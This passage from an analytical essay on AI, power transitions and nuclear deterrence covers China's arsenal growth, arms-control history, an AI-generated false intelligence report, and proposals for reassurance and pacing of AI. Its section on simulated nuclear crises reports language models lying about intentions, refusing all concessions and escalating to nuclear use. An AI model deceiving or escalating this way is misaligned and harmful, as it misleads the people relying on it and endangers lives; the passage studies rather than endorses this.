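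Scholars disagree about why China is expanding its nuclear arsenal. Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan argued in 2023 that China was driven largely by fear of American forces, including missile defences and accurate conventional weapons that might destroy much of a small arsenal. Others emphasise Taiwan, since a larger arsenal might discourage the United States from intervening in a war there. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that China's leaders also see a large arsenal as a symbol of power that will make the United States accept China's rise.

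China could be building silos either to secure its ability to retaliate or to gain status. Silos are easy to find, but a state that fears a disarming strike could still choose them if it plans to launch on warning, as the Pentagon thinks China increasingly does. They also force an attacker to use more warheads. At two warheads per silo, attacking 300 silos would take 600 warheads, about a third of those the United States has deployed. The size of China's arsenal when it stops building would be better evidence of its motive, because a state that wants only to retaliate has less reason to seek parity than one that wants status.

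Under any of these explanations, China is a poor example of a follower in economic decline, because its economy had been gaining on America's for decades when it began to build the silos. Growth made the expansion affordable, and if Hiim and his co-authors are right, even a rising state can continue to fear being disarmed.

### New START and Golden Dome

New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Perry World House says the two main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that the US arsenal might be too small now that China was expanding its own.

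The treaty's expiry also affects China, which was never a party to it. The United States has about 1,900 warheads in storage and could now load some of them onto existing missiles. To match the Russian and Chinese arsenals combined, it would need about 4,900 warheads, eight times as many as China has. American planners might consider that number necessary to deter Russia and China at the same time, but Chinese planners would see a force large enough to disarm China.

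In January 2025 President Trump announced the missile defence plan now called Golden Dome, which includes interceptors in orbit. That May he put the cost at about $175 billion and promised it would be working within about three years. Earlier administrations had intended their defences against long-range missiles mainly to stop an attack by North Korea, but this plan also covers attacks by major powers.

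An American missile defence that would be nearly useless against a full Chinese attack could still worry China. Suppose it could stop 50 warheads. If China launched all 600 warheads, 550 would get through. But if an American strike had already destroyed 90 per cent of them, only ten would get through, and if it had destroyed 95 per cent, none would. To get 50 through after losing 90 per cent, China would need 1,000 warheads. Golden Dome therefore gives China a reason to keep building, although it came too late to have caused the silo construction that analysts found in 2021.

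None of these developments shows that AI has already weakened deterrence. Economic growth, missile defence and AI threaten a follower in different ways and leave it different amounts of time to respond.

| Source of the threat | What the follower could lose | Likely warning | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | The ability to match the leader's spending | Years or decades | Cheaper weapons, or more reliance on high alert |
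| Missile defence | The effect of missiles that survive an attack | Several years, because interceptors are hard to hide | More missiles and new means of delivery |
| AI | The concealment of its launchers and the safety of its command system | Perhaps months, because software is hard to observe | Dispersal, launch on warning and delegated launch |

Growth is the least direct threat, because a state has to spend its new wealth on sensors or interceptors before it can endanger a rival's arsenal. AI could be the most destabilising if it arrived suddenly, because the responses available within months are also the most prone to accidents. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, which may allow more time, but a follower might react to capabilities it feared well before the leader's forces had them.

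### The Chinese ship

AI errors can also cause a crisis. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the fullest account of CNN's story, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

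The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and its familiar format apparently made it look reliable. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. According to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

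All of this rests on four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and neither Schuler nor The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds independent confirmation. One of the four said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), in The Intercept, goes further and suggests the incident could have led to human extinction.

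That seems exaggerated. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. Boarding a ship by force during a war would have been more dangerous, though still a long way from a nuclear exchange. The 2026 incident does show how an AI error can pass through an intelligence system and end up looking like ordinary evidence. People caught the error because they had time to check, which they might not have under launch on warning.

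### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how AI models behave in a nuclear crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie about them.

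Two of the seven scenarios concerned a power transition, and at most six games used them. Payne reports that in every one of these games, the models wrote about closing windows of opportunity and the need to act before the balance shifted. One model playing a declining state wrote that it could not risk looking weak in front of a rising challenger.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline but won six of eight when there was one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a simulated accident escalated an extreme move by GPT-5.2.

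These results are evidence about the models but only very weak evidence about governments. The prompts supplied much of the reasoning. They included a warning to the declining state that looking weak would speed its decline, and one model wrote that its scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The rules also rewarded aggression, since whichever side escalated further gained territory. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one.

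The models also learned from human writing that includes much strategic theory, so their agreement with power transition theory is only weak evidence for it. Payne himself cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

The models' choices may not be stable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports earlier findings that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes models' choices. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where launching was always the winning move, and some recommended launching far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. If governments used such models for advice in a crisis, the advice might depend on how an official phrased the question.

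### Whether a very wide gap could calm relations

A follower with no hope of catching up might stop competing, which would make an arms race less likely. China's earlier behaviour supports this. For decades it made little effort to match an American arsenal many times the size of its own, and it probably stored most of its warheads separately from their missiles. Its rapid build-up came only after it had become much richer and the economic gap had largely closed.

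China could be patient while its economy was catching up. It also believed that a few of its missiles would probably survive an attack, and that this was enough to deter one. A weaker state that expected none of its missiles to survive would have more reason to act. It might stop trying to match the stronger state's arsenal but still insist on being able to retaliate.

A state can stop competing and remain dangerous, as Russia did in the 1990s. Its economy had collapsed, it rarely sent missile submarines to sea, and its warning system was decaying. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway and thought it might be an American missile. President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear launch, and several minutes passed before it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

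Poverty can make this problem worse, because launch on warning is much cheaper than a new fleet of submarines. Good relations can offset some of the danger. Yeltsin had little reason to think that the United States wanted to attack him, so he could wait for better information. The leader of a country that had lost one dispute after another to a far richer rival might interpret the same radar signal as an attack.

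## What could make a large power shift safe

A state that is falling behind has less reason to attack, or to keep its missiles on high alert, if it expects life under a richer rival to be tolerable. The shift could be safer if it were smaller or slower, or if war were more damaging. It could also be safer if the rising state gave up the ability to exploit its strength, or if the state falling behind came to believe that its rival would not want to.

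### How much each change would have to achieve

In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, a declining state attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall from 70 to 50 per cent. To give a sense of scale, the table changes one part of that example at a time.

| Change | In the example | Value of fighting now | Best peace on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The chance of winning falls to 50% at once | 2 | 1 |
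| Smaller shift | The chance falls only to 62% | 2 | 2.08 |
| Slower shift | The chance falls to 50% in three equal steps | 2 | 2.2 |
| Costlier war | War costs 6 instead of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Guaranteed share | The rising state can never take back 12% of the benefits | 2 | 2.08 |
| Better beliefs | There is a one-in-four chance that the rising state will share equally when it could take everything | 2 | 2.13 |

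None of these changes is large. The declining state has no reason to fight if its later chance of victory falls to 62 per cent instead of 50, or if the fall to 50 per cent is spread over three periods. Over two periods, peace would be worth 1.9, which is slightly too little to prevent war. With a guarantee, the declining state accepts about an eighth of the later benefits, even though it has a 70 per cent chance of winning them all by fighting today.

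However, the state would fight if the later chance were 60 per cent instead of 62, and no government can estimate its chances in a future war that precisely. A remedy would therefore have to be much stronger than the calculation requires.

### Sharing technology and its gains

A leader could keep the shift small by sharing its AI. Suppose output doubled every two months and the follower was seven months behind. By Davidson's formula, the leader's economy would be about 11 times as large as the follower's. If the leader shared each advance after two months, its economy would be only twice as large, provided the follower had the chips and factories to use those advances.

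The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes much further. In its scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. States deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which appears to mean that each could destroy the others' computing capacity if the arrangement broke down.

A leader that gives the follower an AI model cannot take it back, just as a state cannot use ships it has scrapped. The follower can therefore rely on a model it already has much more than on a promise to share next year's. But the follower might use the model to overtake the leader, and if the leader publishes the model, terrorists could use it too.

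The leader could instead share its wealth. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, includes technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that might make a rival prefer peace to attack, and payments would serve the same purpose. The declining state in the table needed only a modest share, but it had to be certain of keeping it. The leader can stop payments, and governments can freeze foreign assets, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. Building factories and data centres on the follower's soil would be a safer way to share wealth.

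### Limits on arms and the Washington Naval Treaty

A rising state can also limit its weapons without limiting its growth. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a test of Chadefaux's idea that states can bargain over power itself.

In 1921 the United States was building a fleet that would have rivalled or surpassed Britain's, and its economy was more than five times the size of Japan's. The United States offered to scrap most of the battleships it had under construction if the other naval powers accepted limits. The resulting treaty stopped nearly all new battleship construction for ten years and limited Japan to 60 per cent of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain and the United States each. Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of American strength. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought it could not afford a naval arms race, and partly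 because Britain and the United States agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

The limits on battleships held for almost 15 years. They were fairly easy to check, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio as an insult. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

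The United States then used its economic strength, which the treaty had not limited, to build up its fleet. By 1941 Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall to about 30 per cent of America's, half the 60 per cent that the treaty had allowed and their navy had resented. Japan was the weaker side and had ended a treaty that protected it. In Chadefaux's model neither state would do this, because both know what they would lose. Japanese officers who opposed the treaty blamed it for their country's weakness, but the main cause was the size of the American economy.

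### Protected retaliatory forces and the ABM Treaty

A secure nuclear arsenal raises the damage from an all-out war far above the level that kept the peace in the example. A leading state can help its rival keep such an arsenal, for example by not tracking the rival's submarines or by limiting its own missile defences.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences to 100 interceptors at each of two sites per country, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Since each side had thousands of warheads, both gave up any hope of escaping retaliation by accepting these limits. Each side used satellites to check that the other was complying. In 1983 American satellites found an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, though the Soviet government took six years to admit the violation.

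The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, arguing that the United States needed missile defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Russia's economy was then about 3 per cent of the size of America's at market exchange rates, and it could do little in response. The commitment problem predicts that the stronger side will leave an agreement once its rival can no longer punish it for leaving.

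Russia lost less than that comparison suggests, because American missile defences still cannot stop a full Russian attack. Russia nevertheless developed new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, and in 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several of them, including the Poseidon torpedo, as an answer to the American withdrawal. Golden Dome may prove a more serious consequence of the withdrawal, since the treaty would have banned its orbital interceptors.

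### Promises made before a lead is won

A state on the verge of a much larger lead would find it harder to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival ("trampling"). They see such a promise as a way to spare the United States a preventive war, not as a favour to its adversaries.

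Promises are easy to make, so a rival has little reason to believe one unless something of value is at stake. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost.

| Cost | When the leader pays | Whether it can avoid the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, by keeping its promise | Lost reputation after breaking a public pledge |
| Sunk | Now | No | Money spent on research into making AI obey rules |
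| Instalment | Later | No | The yearly cost of continuing that research |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips that another country holds as security |

Sunk and instalment costs cannot show that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader would accept any loss that a restrained one would. Suppose dominating its rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 20 in a preventive war. The restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive leader would accept a loss of up to 120, because it would both avoid the war and go on to dominate its rival.

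Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they change what the leader gains by breaking its word. If breaking its promise would lose it more than 100, even the aggressive leader would keep it, and the rival would not need to know which kind of leader it faced.

The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to deter the leader today may be trivial once it has won. A $1 trillion security deposit held by a third party would be about 3 per cent of the United States' present GDP, but only 0.3 per cent if its economy grew tenfold. Concern for reputation may also deter less. Other states punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, which would matter little to a country that no longer needed them. American voters might not mind a broken promise that benefited them.

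The type-shift problem is that a leader's intentions can change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may become more ambitious as dominance becomes achievable. Suppose the rival would lose 20 units from a preventive war and 100 from being dominated. In Patell and Guest's model, it attacks if it thinks the chance that a restrained America turns aggressive is above 20 per cent. If each presidential election carried a 10 per cent chance of this, the chance over three elections would be about 27 per cent.

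This part of the model seems to need the further assumption that some future government will value domination more than was expected when the penalty was set. Otherwise, a penalty that would restrain an aggressive leader should also restrain a leader that became aggressive later. Such a government could easily arise, but this makes the type-shift problem largely a matter of how big the penalty is.

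### Making exploitation impossible

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it impossible for the leader to trample anyone. The United States might build AI that could not design decisive weapons, or AI that could but would always refuse. Delaney's proposal to train AI never to help overthrow foreign governments is an example.

Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's parameters can cheaply train the refusals away. A rival would have to confirm both that the AI systems it knew about were safe and that no secret ones existed. A harmless-looking model might still make scientific discoveries that led to new weapons. It might also help build a successor without the restriction. Making the restriction impossible for later versions to remove would be dangerous if it were badly written.

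A more concrete idea is for the United States to put many of its AI chips, as security, in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. This would also solve the problem of when to return the deposit, since the chips could stay abroad indefinitely. But a state with decisive military power might take them back by force, and it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to the plan.

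Some proposed measures are more ordinary. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes and a larger say in the use of force. Patell and Guest point out that such a law would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to a two-day surprise attack by machines. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

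These measures might be enough if the rival was unsure that it was in danger. In the example above, it attacked only if it thought domination more than 20 per cent likely. Suppose it puts the chance that AI can give a decisive advantage at 80 per cent, the chance that America would then get it first at 80 per cent, and the chance that America would use it to dominate the rival at 50 per cent. Multiplied together, these give a 32 per cent chance of domination, so the rival attacks. If restraint lowered the last figure from 50 per cent to 31, it would prevent the war. That seems a realistic aim for a package of partial measures, whereas complete reassurance does not.

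### Resilience instead of reassurance

Mazarr relies less on binding the leading state. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, therefore centres on protecting data centres and society at large so well that an attack would achieve little. Each side would also need good intelligence about the other's progress and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

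Much depends on that last condition, because two states that stay roughly level in AI have little reason to fear each other's lead. Mazarr expects them to stay level because he thinks progress will be gradual and uneven. His strategy is less useful to a state that has already fallen far behind.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is more modest still. It aims for the United States to avoid disaster however the race goes, without trying to win or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry hard to cripple and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals developed. This would discourage a preventive attack without requiring the rivals to trust each other. But the follower would still not know how the leader meant to behave afterwards, so it would have to protect its own forces, perhaps by the riskier methods.

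### Whether restraint is rational

Others want the leader to press its advantage. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) urges the American president to organise "moonshot" programmes modelled on the likes of the Manhattan Project. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that stopping China from evading export controls and copying American models might "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and that such a lead would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

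By Davidson's formula, a leader 12 to 24 months ahead would be two to four times as large as the follower if output doubled every year, and at least 64 times as large if output doubled every two months. Pressing ahead would therefore be fairly safe if AI progressed slowly, but would give the follower the strongest reason to attack if it progressed quickly. A government that pressed ahead would be gambling, perhaps rightly, that fear of nuclear war would deter its rival. A longer lead could also give the leader time to slow down and make its AI safer, if it was willing to give up some of the lead to do so.

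RAND's game models help explain why states might race even when both would prefer not to. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up sabotaging each other although cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, describes the race in the same terms. Repeated play encourages cooperation in most such games, because each player can punish a betrayal later, but Root finds that it makes the rivalry worse in his model. This could happen in a real race if a state expects to win outright and so need not worry about later punishment.

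Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, take the opposite view, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This depends on what a state would get by racing alone. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and racing alone is worth 5, so a state does better by racing if its rival holds back. Now suppose racing alone also carries a risk of a disaster worth −5, such as losing control of the AI or provoking an attack. Once that risk exceeds 20 per cent, racing alone is worth less than 3 on average. The game then becomes the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe, in which a state does better by holding back if its rival does too.

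Root's model comes closer to this view when he adds dangers that build up over time, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous advanced AI is, which game theory cannot settle. Even if Martin and Kelly are right, each government still needs a way to know that the other is holding back.

### Slowing the pace, and checking that rivals do too

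Several proposals from 2026 would slow the shift itself. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed American legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

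If only American companies waited, three waits of 75 days would erase the average seven-month lag of the best Chinese models. The smaller power shift would be good for stability, but American leaders would have a reason to insist that China wait too. Similarly, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai reads Anthropic's idea of a pause as depending on verification and on laboratories in both countries stopping together.

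Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to pursue through the G20 in 2027, covers human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. It would affect what governments believe about each other's AI more than how fast AI develops. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development could proceed safely.

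Rivals could check some of these limits much more easily than others. Satellites can find large data centres, so a cap on the number of chips in one place would be the nearest equivalent of a limit on battleships. But if better software halves the computing power needed for a given result every six months, then after two years a fixed cap would allow results that once needed 16 times as much. A waiting period would be harder to check, because a company can use a model internally without anyone outside knowing. Evaluators inside the laboratories could see this, but China and the United States would have little reason to trust each other's evaluators.

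In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are so closely connected that inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets to verify a limit. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware. This might calm fears of a sudden military advantage, but it would do nothing about an economic gap, because civilian AI would produce the growth.

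China may also reject any deal that preserves an American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept permanent second place. He suggests that the United States be ready to use the threat of "throttling" China, presumably by holding back Chinese AI development, to encourage a deal in which both countries slow down. The threat might work, but it could also confirm Chinese suspicions of containment. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that the two governments agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year break, and that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that the talks could become another attempt at containment.

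Smaller agreements may be easier to reach. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) recommends shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the United States can make the race safer without slowing down or sharing its best models. These approaches might prevent a panic about the gap between the two countries, but they would not narrow it.

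IFP recommends that the two governments use their talks to prepare verification measures now, before they agree on any limits. That is sensible because they may have very little time later. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a forum post, predicts that the president will make the main decisions in an emergency, without years of preparation in which officials could learn to verify the use of computing power. The faster AI widened the gap, the less time inspectors would have to develop methods that both sides trusted.
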